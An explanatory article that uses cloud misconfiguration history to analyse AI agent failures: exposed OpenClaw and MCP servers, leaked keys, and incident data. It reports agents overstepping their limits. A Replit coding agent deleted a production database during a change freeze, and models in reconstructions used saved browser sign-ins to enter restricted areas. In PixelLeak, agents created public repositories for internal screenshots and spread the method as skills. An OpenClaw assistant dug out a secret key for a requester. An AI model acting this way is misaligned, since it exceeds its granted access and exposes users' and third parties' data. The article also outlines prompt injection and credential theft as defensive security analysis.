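# What the History of Cloud Misconfiguration Breaches Predicts about AI Agent Deployment Failures

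## Cloud misconfiguration, AI agents and the test used to compare them

Cloud computing is renting storage and computing power from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A cloud misconfiguration is a setting that lets a rented system do or reveal more than the customer intended, even though the software works as designed. Customers have lost data this way for more than a decade, through publicly readable storage, access keys left in files, and accounts with more permissions than they needed. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. They now run on the same infrastructure and hold the same kinds of keys. How far do past cloud breaches predict the failures of AI agents?

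Some people in the security trade think past cloud misconfiguration breaches predict AI agent deployment failures very closely. Shashwat Sehgal said in the interview *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security* that "history is going to repeat itself with AI agents", because developers are again granting broad permissions for work whose needs they cannot foresee. Sehgal runs a security company, P0 Security, so he has a stake in this claim, but it is specific enough to check against incidents.

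The history of cloud breaches is a good guide to the weaknesses in agent deployments but a poorer guide to how those weaknesses lead to harm. Servers that require no password, keys that the wrong program can reach and permissions broader than the task needs all recur with agents, and cloud engineers already know most of the fixes. But an open storage folder does no harm until an outsider finds it, while agents often cause harm without an outsider. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. Some agent failures also have no close precedent in the cloud, because every setting was right and the model still chose a harmful action.

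### Buckets, credentials and roles

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. Each file has a web address, and permissions determine who can open it. According to AWS's *What is Amazon S3?*, buckets are private unless the owner grants access, and a separate setting that blocks public access is on by default. The owner can still make a bucket public by turning that setting off and attaching a policy that grants public access. The policy covers all the owner's files in the bucket unless it is limited to specific ones, so a policy meant to publish a logo can also expose a customer list.

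A credential is a key, token or password that a program presents to prove it may act. A copied key generally works as well for a thief as for its owner, so it matters how long the key stays valid. Long-term access keys work until someone withdraws them, while temporary credentials expire by themselves. People and programs usually get temporary credentials by taking on a role, which is a set of permissions not tied to any one user. AWS's *IAM roles* describes how this works in identity and access management (IAM), the system that controls who may do what in an AWS account. One policy lists who may take on the role, another lists what the role allows, and a session lasts twelve hours at most. If the first policy is too broad, a stranger can take on the role; if the second is too broad, a legitimate program gets too much power, which can go unnoticed for years because the program still works.

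The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines least privilege as the rule that a system should limit users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum access their tasks require. That wording dates from 2015 and fits an AI agent exactly. Practice is looser. AWS denies all access until a policy grants it, but it also advises newcomers, who may not yet know which permissions they need, that they can start with broad ones and narrow them later. Someone has to remember to do that, and Sehgal complains that in the early cloud, access granted for speed tended to become permanent.

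A misconfiguration differs from a software flaw in who can fix it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes an incident in which a bug in an agent-facing service from Asana exposed data across customers. The fault was in Asana's own code. When a customer opens a storage bucket to the public by mistake, the software works as intended and the customer has to change a setting. Cloud providers publish a division of security duties along these lines, called the shared responsibility model. NIST's *misconfiguration* entry notes that the institute generally counts both flaws and bad settings as vulnerabilities, but separates them for one of its validation programmes. The distinction matters here because a patch can fix a flaw but not a bad setting.

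### How an agent acts, and on whose authority

An AI agent can take actions itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber agencies in five countries, describes an agent's usual parts: a language model, tools, external data sources, memory and a way of planning.

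Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools or data to agents through that protocol. Errico and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an assistant for a flight from London to New York. The assistant's software connects to a booking company's MCP server and requests a list of its tools. The server lists flight search, seat selection, reservation and payment, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model chooses flight search and fills in the cities and dates. The server runs the search and returns the results, which are added to the text the model is working from, and the model uses them to choose the next call. Because the model chooses the calls as it goes, rather than following a sequence set by a programmer, nobody can inspect the sequence beforehand.

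Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July revision of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled" and says that a person should always be able to refuse a call. The word "should" makes this a recommendation; a requirement would use "must". Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, the application the person is using, responsible for consent and authorisation, so the safeguards depend on whoever built that application. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

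An agent has only the authority that people give it or leave within its reach. Sometimes a user lends it their own access. The NSA describes users of the MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers store code, granting blanket access that let tools read and write in both private and public repositories. Sometimes a company runs the agent under a cloud role. And sometimes the agent finds a credential that nobody meant it to use. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed an agent's entry into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

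Permissions granted deliberately are often too broad as well. The joint guidance gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Someone who lacks these legitimate permissions can get such an agent to misuse them, which makes the agent a "confused deputy". One way to do this is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

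More people can also make these mistakes now. Connecting two systems used to take an engineer, who read the documentation and wrote the code. Errico and colleagues point out that a product manager can now connect a data warehouse, an email account and a customer-support system to one agent during ordinary work, without an engineer.

### Three questions and three verdicts

Errico and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, and the whole comparison depends on that distinction. A bug makes a program behave contrary to its own logic. A misconfiguration exposes abilities that the operators did not mean to grant. In the third kind, which Errico and colleagues describe as the system "working as designed", an agent issues well-formed calls and follows every available policy, but the calls together disclose information that nobody wanted disclosed. News reports call all three AI incidents,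 so a count of such incidents cannot show whether agents are repeating the history of cloud misconfiguration.

The test applied from here on is this reference's own device, not an established standard. It asks three things of each agent failure:

1. Was an ordinary configuration error enough to cause it?
2. Would a control already standard in the cloud have stopped it?
3. Did an outsider turn the error into harm, or did the system itself?

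An error was "enough" if nothing else had to be broken or subverted, so that anyone or anything that came upon the opening could have done the damage, even if damage was not certain. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live production database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline in two versions. In one, the software's tests ran against the production database, which was the reported cause of the incident. In the other, they ran against a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one. Over all the reconstructions, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the reported cause present, and in at most 1% without it. Removing the error therefore removed nearly all the harm, but when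 the error was present, the outcome still depended on what the model did in that run, an element of chance that an open bucket does not have.

The answer to the second question is yes only if a standard control would have prevented or undone the harm; reducing the harm is not enough. A control counts as standard if the large cloud providers offered and recommended it before agents came into wide use. Examples include private storage, expiring credentials, narrow roles, denials that override any grant, and saved versions of deleted files.

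Official opinion is divided on how often the answer will be yes. The joint guidance treats AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, which organisations should protect within their existing security frameworks. The NSA helped write that guidance, but in the same spring it warned in its own paper on MCP of "novel and systemic risks" that established defences do not adequately address. Each view can be true of different incidents, which is a reason to ask the question case by case.

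On the third question, an outsider is anyone who exploits the opening on purpose, including someone who plants text for the agent to read. "The system itself" covers harm that nobody was trying to cause. The answers give three verdicts:

| Verdict | Configuration error enough? | Standard cloud control would have stopped it? | Who turned it into harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Yes | Yes | An outsider |
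| Changed repeat | Any other combination | Any other combination | Either |
| New | No | No | Either |

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to answer guests' email. The hotel keeps its bookings in a cloud storage bucket, and the agent's role can read and delete everything in it. The hotel leaves the agent's server on the internet without a login, and a stranger connects and copies the bookings. This counts as a repeat of earlier cloud breaches because the missing login was enough to allow the theft, a login would have stopped it, and an outsider carried it out.

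Suppose instead that there is no attacker. The manager asks the agent to clear out some old test files, and it also deletes last year's bookings. The agent's permission to delete bookings was enough to allow the loss, and a role limited to the test files would have prevented it. This case is a changed repeat because the agent did the damage rather than an attacker.

Suppose the hotel corrects its settings so that the agent can only read bookings and send email, both of which its job requires. A guest writes to ask why her room has gone. The agent finds a double booking and explains it to her, giving the other guest's name and dates of stay. No setting was wrong and an access system would have approved each step, so the failure counts as new. An engineer might object that companies have long been able to filter outgoing data, as the NSA recommends. Anyone who thinks such a filter would have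 caught a name and two dates should classify the failure as a changed repeat. Most disagreements will be about the test's second question.

### What past cases can predict

A comparison of this sort can predict kinds of failure because cloud services and AI agents share credentials, roles and the temptation to grant broad access and narrow it later. It can also indicate the order in which fixes arrive. A product tends to come first, then a protective option, then a secure default, meaning a protective setting that applies unless someone turns it off. S3's access control lists, an older way of granting access to a bucket, predate IAM, and AWS now disables them by default. MCP is at the middle stage. It began without authentication and gained support for it in March 2025, according to Errico and colleagues, but the NSA still described authorisation as optional in May 2026.

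The comparison cannot show how often failures occur, because neither record counts the storage buckets that stayed closed or the agents that ran without failing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, states that it is not a census and cannot yield failure rates. It cites similar warnings from older fields. A database of disclosed data breaches warns that legal reporting requirements skew its contents, and NASA's voluntary aviation reporting scheme states that its reports cannot show how often something happens.

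The catalogue's figures are easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, where a real party got hurt, from demonstrated attacks, which researchers have only shown to be possible. Replit's deletion is a realised harm, while a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data is a demonstrated attack, since nobody documented a harmed customer. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved realised harm. Excluding the ten most prolific sources raises the share to 40%, so the figure depends heavily on who publishes. The share is 54% for fully autonomous systems and 8% for those that wait for a person's approval. Supervision may not explain this gap, because the approval group contains only two records of attacks in the wild or spontaneous failures, the classes where realised harm is common.

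The same caution applies to the percentages from Wang and colleagues. They measure what a model does once it encounters the hazard. The share of real deployments in which an agent would encounter such a hazard is unknown.

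## Storage and agents left open to the internet

Incident records leave out buckets that stayed closed, but internet scans can count both open and closed ones. Exposure is therefore one of the few failures for which researchers have published rates. They have scanned for open cloud storage since 2011 but for open agents only recently. Both sets of rates depend heavily on which systems the scanners could find.

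### How a bucket becomes public

New S3 buckets were already private by default when researchers found thousands of public ones, so someone had opened each of them, on purpose or by mistake. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to do this. An access control list sets who may do what with a bucket or a single file, and a bucket policy can use wildcards to cover many files at once.

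An access control list can name particular AWS accounts or either of two predefined groups. "AllUsers" means everyone on the internet. "AuthenticatedUsers" means anyone signed in to any AWS account, and anyone can open one, but an administrator could mistake the group for people signed in to the company's own account. Continella and colleagues were able to read the access lists of 13,046 buckets, and 1,647 of those lists granted some permission to this group. They suspect the number was fairly low because AWS's web console did not make the group easy to select.

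Listing, reading and writing the files in a storage bucket are separate permissions. A stranger who can list the files sees their names but may not be able to open them. A stranger who can write to the bucket can add or replace files. The most dangerous permission is the right to change the access list. Continella and colleagues found 3,415 buckets where anonymous visitors had this right, including some that were otherwise closed to outsiders. A visitor could grant themselves access, copy or alter the files, and then restore the original list.

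### What the scans found

S3 has no public directory of bucket names, so a scanner has to guess them or find them elsewhere. In 2013 the security company Rapid7 identified 12,328 buckets this way and found that 1,951 of them, or about one in six, were public.

Continella and colleagues ran a much larger scan between February and June 2018 and found 240,461 buckets in three ways. They generated about 8.6 million guesses at names from dictionary words, short letter combinations and small misspellings, which led to 132,686 real buckets. They found another 105,307 through records of past domain-name lookups, and 2,468 more through the home pages of the million most visited websites and a search engine for web page code.

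Their program then requested each bucket's list of files from S3 to see whether the bucket would provide it. To test whether strangers could read the files, the program requested only the headers of up to 30 files picked at random, so it never read their contents. Testing write access required writing to the bucket, so the program uploaded a small text file that told the owner about the problem and how to fix it.

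Strangers could read files in roughly one bucket in ten, though the paper's exact figures differ between sections. Its introduction gives 11.01% of buckets as listable, 8.46% as readable and 2.29% as writable. The counts in its results section work out to higher shares, with 34,145 buckets listable (14.2%), 27,492 containing readable files (11.4%) and 6,599 writable (2.7%).

Many buckets are public on purpose because they supply pictures to websites, and more than half the files in the public buckets were .jpg images. But judging by file names alone, Continella and colleagues found 249 readable buckets that held what looked like copies of databases and 84 that held .pem files, a format often used for private keys. These are likely leaks rather than confirmed ones, since file names don't prove what a file contains and a .pem file can also hold a harmless public certificate.

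Guessing bucket names is also more likely to miss vulnerable buckets than other public ones. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learned naming habits from bucket names in lookup records and published code, and used them to guess new names. Buckets counted as vulnerable if they exposed files with sensitive-looking names or let strangers write or delete files or change permissions. Vulnerable public buckets were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard-to-guess name, possibly because some owners treated the name as a kind of password.

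Cable and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the problem. When they rebuilt the 2018 scanner, over 99% of the buckets it found had names of three or four characters, while 98% of the buckets in lookup records had longer names. That criticism is only partly fair to the 2018 study, which took 44% of its buckets from lookup records. Cable and colleagues also had to choose scanner settings that the original paper left out.

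They found that security on AWS was getting worse, too. Buckets updated in the past year were on average four times more likely to be vulnerable than those updated over the past ten. Making buckets private by default had not been enough to prevent this, and AWS later tightened its defaults further.

### Who finds an open bucket, and how soon

Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023), in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, set up decoys to measure scanning for exposed cloud storage. In February 2022 they opened 112 buckets to the public, filled them with fake client lists, mailboxes and keys, and watched them for six months.

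A stranger listed the files in one of the decoy buckets within 40 minutes, but the first upload came after 10 days and the first successful download after 27. If these decoys were typical, an owner who noticed the mistake within a week or two could have closed the bucket before anyone copied a file.

A hard-to-guess name hides a bucket, but less well once the name appears anywhere else. Buckets named after companies attracted the most visitors, and one called "teslaproduction" drew visits from 467 different internet addresses. Buckets with random 16-character names that the researchers had not published drew visits from about one address each over six months, while those with similar names that the researchers had leaked on sites such as GitHub and Twitter drew visits from about six.

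Some visitors meant well. The first file anyone uploaded was a guide to making the bucket private. A second experiment used 120 buckets named after 60 large companies. Scanners paid more attention to companies that invite reports of security flaws, so some were probably looking for rewards. Each bucket also held a document with a login for a server that the researchers controlled. But eight visitors downloaded the document and tried the login, making more than 3,000 attempts between them.

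Owners of open storage buckets tended to learn of the exposure after strangers had found it. When Cable and colleagues left 35 vulnerable buckets open, strangers visited within 24 hours, but AWS took four months to send a warning. By October 2022 AWS was sometimes faster, warning Izhikevich and colleagues about two of their 120 buckets after nine days.

The "repeat" verdict is modeled on breaches of open storage buckets. In these breaches, one wrong setting is enough to expose the data, an outsider does the damage, and keeping the bucket private would have prevented it.

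### OpenClaw and its four counts

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server and message through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can read email, use a web browser and run commands. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later.

*OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* (Cruz, 2026), a study by the security company Bitsight, explains how users came to expose OpenClaw to the internet. During set-up, users choose whether the assistant accepts connections from the same machine only, from any network, or through a private network. Someone who rents a server and wants to reach the assistant from a phone tends to choose "any network". OpenClaw then blocks the control page because the user is connecting from a different machine.

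Cruz saw users get around this in two ways. Some installed a relay program on the server, which made every visitor look local and could leave the assistant with no login. Others turned on an option with "insecure" in its name. That option still required a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password. Versions released before the final renaming could also run without authentication.

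Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw accepts outside connections by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, states that the assistant accepts only local connections unless the user changes this. Techzine, reporting on research by the security company SecurityScorecard, states that it listens on every network from the start. Cruz's account fits Censys' claim better, since users had to get past at least one block. If Censys is right, OpenClaw resembles S3 in that it was closed by default and its owners opened it.

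News reports gave very different totals for the exposed assistants. Two of the best-known totals came from SecurityScorecard and appeared in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. All four totals in the table date from early 2026.

| Source | Exposed instances | What the number covers |
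|---|---|---|
| Censys | 21,639 | Control pages found by their title, as of 31 January |
| Cruz | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances on one port, added up over daily scans from 27 January to 8 February |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's count when it announced its findings, around 9 February |
| *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances* | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's running count at the time of the article |

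Part of the difference comes from growth, since Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and SecurityScorecard's count was 24,034 when its investigation began. The rest comes from differences in method. Censys searched for pages with the two older names, although some users had already moved to the third. Cruz's total includes assistants that their owners had since switched off, but it misses any that used a different port. SecurityScorecard counted instances, and its 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses.

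Later figures differ even more, by a factor of about eight. longform.social reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live instances on 31 March. According to Claw Times, a security executive who ran a live Censys search at a conference that spring got almost half a million. Both counts came from Censys, so a total means little without the query that produced it.

A stranger who can reach an assistant cannot necessarily control it. Censys found that most of the instances still required a token. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of its 40,214 instances, or 32%, as open to remote code execution, meaning a stranger could run commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the flagged share as 35.4%. The company may have used different definitions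 or taken the figures at different times as the count changed.

Many of the exploitable instances had a software flaw as well as a bad setting. OpenClaw's developers released fixes on 29 January, but HEAL Security reports that 78% of the exposed instances were still running older versions. There is less evidence of break-ins. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, but that does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

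Whether a case is a repeat or a changed repeat depends on how the intruder got in. If the owner left the assistant open with no login or a one-letter password, the case is a repeat, because the setting alone let an outsider in to do harm and an ordinary login would have stopped them. If the intruder also needed an unpatched flaw, the case is a changed repeat. That change has little to do with AI, since people were failing to update exposed servers long before Amazon rented out storage.

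Open assistants are easier to find than open buckets. A bucket name can be up to 64 characters long, and Cable and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^101 possible names. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and OpenClaw uses a known port. Bitsight scanned that port across the whole internet every day, taking a few hours each time. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on the port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some of the attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones attacked the software around the language model instead.

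### MCP servers without a login

MCP servers have a similar problem. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and internet search engines. An address counted as an MCP server only if it answered the protocol's opening message correctly. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them for security flaws.

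Of those 414 servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard scheme for giving a program limited access to an account. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, which overstates the finding because some used fixed tokens or keys instead. The share of servers that let anyone use their tools without a credential is a better measure of what a stranger can do. Only one of the four scans recorded it, finding 106 such servers out of 464, or 23%.

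Even so, both percentages probably overstate the problem. The study could not confirm or test servers that responded to the scanner's first message by requiring a login, so its totals leave out the best-protected servers. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports a separate scan's count of servers that let anyone connect without credentials, but it gives no count of closed servers for comparison.

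Padilla's most worrying result is that the 640 servers had 687 tools for running commands on the machines behind them, with no authentication required. Padilla identified the tools by their descriptions and by names such as "run_command", and sent them only harmless test commands. If the tools work as described, anyone who finds one of these servers can take over the machine.

Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities to the people who maintain the servers. In one case a search tool passed the user's text straight to a database, so a visitor could alter the query. In another, a tool would fetch any web address, including the internal one that returns a cloud machine's credentials. These are mostly bugs rather than misconfigurations, so they are weak evidence that the history of cloud misconfiguration is repeating.

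Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some had probably run on a developer's laptop or a temporary test site. Strangers have less time to find a server that disappears within days, which limits the danger, but the server may come back at another address with the same fault. The servers with the most serious problems also tended to stay up longer, with only 9 of the 41 gone after the three days.

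Padilla blames the missing logins on the protocol's history. MCP began as a way to connect programs on the same computer, where the operating system keeps strangers out. Support for connections over the internet came later, and the usual starter tool still produces a server with no login. Padilla compares MCP to Elasticsearch and Redis, two database programs that originally accepted network connections without a password. They are a closer precedent than S3, because an S3 bucket starts private and the owner has to open it.

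An agent server that lets anyone use its tools repeats the mistake of leaving cloud storage open to the internet. The hotel's agent server, which had no login, is an example. Padilla showed that this is possible but did not document any victims.

### What a stranger can do with an open agent

An open bucket exposes the files in it, but a stranger who takes control of an open agent can use everything its owner connected to it, such as an email account, a code repository or a company's cloud account. Cruz points out that the intruder could read the owner's mail and send messages in the owner's name.

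The agent can also help the intruder look for credentials. Cruz tested this on one of Bitsight's own OpenClaw installations, first asking for the configuration file. The reply did not include the secret key for the language model. On the second attempt, the assistant ran a series of commands, searched files and settings, and returned the key. According to *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the control pages of such assistants store keys for several AI services.

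Open buckets can lead to the same kind of harm, but it takes more steps. The visitors who tried the planted login in the honeybucket study had to download a document, read it and then connect to another machine. Intruders can also do damage through a writable bucket if other programs use its files. In February 2018, strangers overwrote files in the bucket of a *Los Angeles Times* website, adding code that mined cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Continella and colleagues found 39 other websites with the same weakness. An intruder who reaches an agent does not need a second program, because the agent can already search, send and run things.

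Experts disagree about how much the agent's independence matters. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, considers OpenClaw unusual because it can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. SecurityScorecard says the immediate risk is "not autonomy, but access". SecurityScorecard seems right about open control pages, because the intruder decides what to do and the damage depends on how much the agent can reach. Giving the agent fewer permissions would limit the damage, as it would for any other program.

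### PixelLeak: agents that published the files themselves

The agents' independence mattered much more in a case from September 2026. Glow's *PixelLeak* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, where anyone could view them. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories, or project folders. Nobody had broken in, and the companies had not made their own repositories public.

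The cause was an ordinary request from developers, who asked agents to change the look of a page and include before-and-after screenshots so that colleagues could review the change. GitHub has an upload feature for such images, but at the time it worked only in a web browser, and coding agents mostly work through typed commands. Some agents therefore created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

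Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted that images stored in the private project would not display for reviewers, and it was also trying to keep extra files out of the project. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and created a new public repository for them. It considered whether the reviewers could see the images, but not who else could.

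The leaked images included customer records as well as page designs. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent posted screenshots of a billing screen that showed a utility company's records. At a financial firm, the images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, the agent had found gitshot by itself.

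The habit could also spread when agents saved the method as a "skill", a set of written instructions that an agent reuses. At one software company, more than a dozen agents did this within about a week of the first postings, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months before release. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026) reports that GitHub's command-line tool can now attach images, but that saved skills may still contain instructions to use the old method.

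All of these figures come from Glow, a security vendor that did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check the scale. The behaviour itself is more certain, because Glow described the laboratory test in detail and another source reports a similar case. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an OpenClaw agent that apparently had access to a security firm's internal reports and published material from them on an open website, correctly crediting the source.

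Companies exposed screenshots before agents existed. Gizmodo's *An Employee Surveillance Company Leaked Over 21 Million Screenshots Online* describes a firm that captured employees' screens every few minutes and left the images where outsiders could find them. A storage bucket exposes files when a person picks the wrong setting, and a stranger later finds them. In PixelLeak, the project stayed private as its owner intended, but the agent made images public by copying material out of it to finish a task.

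PixelLeak repeats earlier cloud failures in a changed form. The agent exposed the images itself, with no outsider involved, and needed only a developer's login that allowed it to create public repositories. The usual company-wide controls would often have failed, because in 93% of cases the images were in repositories under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. But a credential that let the agent write only to the one private project would have prevented the exposure, and narrow permissions are a standard cloud control.

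One could argue that the login was not misconfigured, because developers are supposed to be able to create repositories in their own accounts. That would change the answer to the first question but not the verdict, as long as a narrow credential would have worked. A harder problem is that a narrow credential protects the company only if the agent cannot also reach a broader one. These agents often ran on the developer's own laptop, where the developer's full login may also be stored. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that security teams should configure agents not to work unattended. A person who approves each step might notice a new public repository.

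## Leaked and stray credentials

Stray credentials, such as the full logins that the PixelLeak agents may have been able to reach, have caused cloud breaches for years. Typically, a programmer writes a key into code or a settings file, someone copies the file to a public place, and a stranger finds the key and uses it before the owner revokes it. AI agents can now leak keys in the same way, and they sometimes use stray keys they find.

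### How a key gets out

Programs need keys to reach databases and online services, and the quickest way to supply one is to write it into the code. It is slightly tidier to keep the key in a separate file, often called ".env", which holds environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts). Either file can end up on GitHub, where programmers upload their work as "commits", or saved sets of changes. Old versions stay available, so a key deleted in a later commit is still readable in the history.

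*How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), by Michael Meli, Matthew McNiece and Bradley Reaves, is the main measurement of this problem. They searched newly uploaded public files on GitHub for nearly six months from October 2017, and examined a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. To limit false alarms, they looked only for private keys and service keys with a recognisable format. They found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, and almost 1,800 new secrets appeared on a typical day. Their search usually found a new key within about 20 seconds of its upload, so a thief could have done the same.

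Meli and colleagues then checked how long the secrets stayed up. About 12% were gone after a day and 19% after roughly two weeks. Owners who noticed the mistake tended to notice it quickly.

Keeping a repository private gives only limited protection to the credentials in it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2018 complaint against Uber, intruders got into engineers' GitHub accounts in 2016 with passwords that had leaked from other websites. In a private repository they found an AWS key that gave them access to Uber's S3 storage. They downloaded 16 files, which included about 25.6 million names and email addresses and 607,000 driver's licence numbers from the United States. Uber had an earlier breach in 2014, after an engineer posted an AWS key publicly on GitHub. If the key in the private repository had expired after a few hours, it would probably have been useless by the time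 the intruders found it.

Programmers still seem to be less careful with secrets in private repositories. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it has an incentive to report large numbers, but it publishes its counting rules.

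Keys also leak through open storage buckets. In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) started from a public index of about 453,000 open buckets at four cloud providers. They downloaded the kinds of files that often hold keys, such as scripts and settings files, picked out strings that looked like credentials, and harmlessly tested each one against its service. They found 215 leaks with working credentials, which is firmer evidence than the file names in the 2018 bucket scan. The true number is higher, because the researchers left out every type of secret they could not test safely.

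El Yadmani and colleagues reported 160 of the leaks to the buckets' owners, and 95 were later fixed, although only twenty organisations replied. Some owners closed the bucket without revoking the key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. They also describe how database keys for Toyota stayed in a public GitHub repository for almost five years, exposing the personal information of 296,019 customers.

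### Seconds to use, years to revoke

Thieves can act much faster than owners. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test in which decoy servers handed out fake ".env" files. The AWS credentials in them were canary tokens, which send an alert when somebody tries to use them. Over six days in August and September 2026, one group of machines stole more than 50 sets of these credentials. On two of those days, the alerts showed a first attempt to use a stolen key within ten seconds of the theft. AWS refused the requests because the tokens' role denied everything.

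The thieves tried the keys on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, and asked for one of its cheapest models. They may have wanted to use the models at the victim's expense, or to check that the keys worked before selling them. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes other tools that automate this check. They look up the key's owner in AWS, list the available models and try to run one. The stolen key at Uber was valuable for the data it gave access to, but a key that gives access to no interesting data can now be worth stealing for the computing a thief can run on the victim's account.

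Owners take far longer to respond to a leaked secret than the ten seconds a thief needs. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid when it found them in 2022, and in January 2026 more than 64% still worked. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, cites a much shorter time from Verizon's 2025 breach report, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. The two figures would be compatible if Verizon's median covers only leaks that somebody eventually fixed.

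GitGuardian attributes the delay in revoking keys to the work involved. Teams copy one key into build systems, several repositories and other teams' settings, so revoking it breaks everything that still uses it. Many owners therefore leave the key active.

### The count for 2025

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly rise it has recorded. But public commits grew by about 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The increase reflects more people uploading more code, and more than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

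Leaks of keys for AI services grew much faster. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 of these keys, an increase of 81%. Some of that growth may come from better detection, because the company added many detectors for AI services during the year. But new services also create new leaks. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek became popular early in 2025, and GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for its services that year.

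### Keys for MCP servers

An MCP server usually needs a credential for the service behind it, such as a database or a design program. People often put that credential in the configuration file that tells the agent's software which servers to start and how. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, the protocol's first full year. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when found. The most common working types were Google keys and logins for PostgreSQL databases.

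GitGuardian found set-up guides for popular servers that show the key typed directly into the configuration file, and PostgreSQL examples that include the username and password in the database's address. These instructions encourage users to do the same, and a beginner who then makes the project public exposes the key or password.

These credentials also tend to be long-lived. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers which found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Padilla's scan of live servers found almost the same share for OAuth, so the low figure is probably not due to how either sample was chosen.

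Companies that host many MCP servers can concentrate the risk. GitGuardian's researchers found a bug at Smithery, a popular hosting service and directory for these servers, that exposed a token with far too many permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run commands on more than 3,000 hosted servers and collect the keys of thousands of customers. The researchers demonstrated an attack that began with a software flaw, but the token's excessive permissions made the flaw much worse.

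Uploading an MCP configuration file that contains a live password repeats the older cloud failure. A stranger who finds the password can use it to get in, even if the model makes no mistakes. Temporary credentials or a check before upload would prevent the harm.

### Do coding agents leak more than people?

GitGuardian has also measured leaks in code written with an AI agent. It identified commits made with Claude Code by the line that usually names the tool as co-author. For all of 2025, it reports a leak rate of 3.2% for these commits and 1.5% for all public commits.

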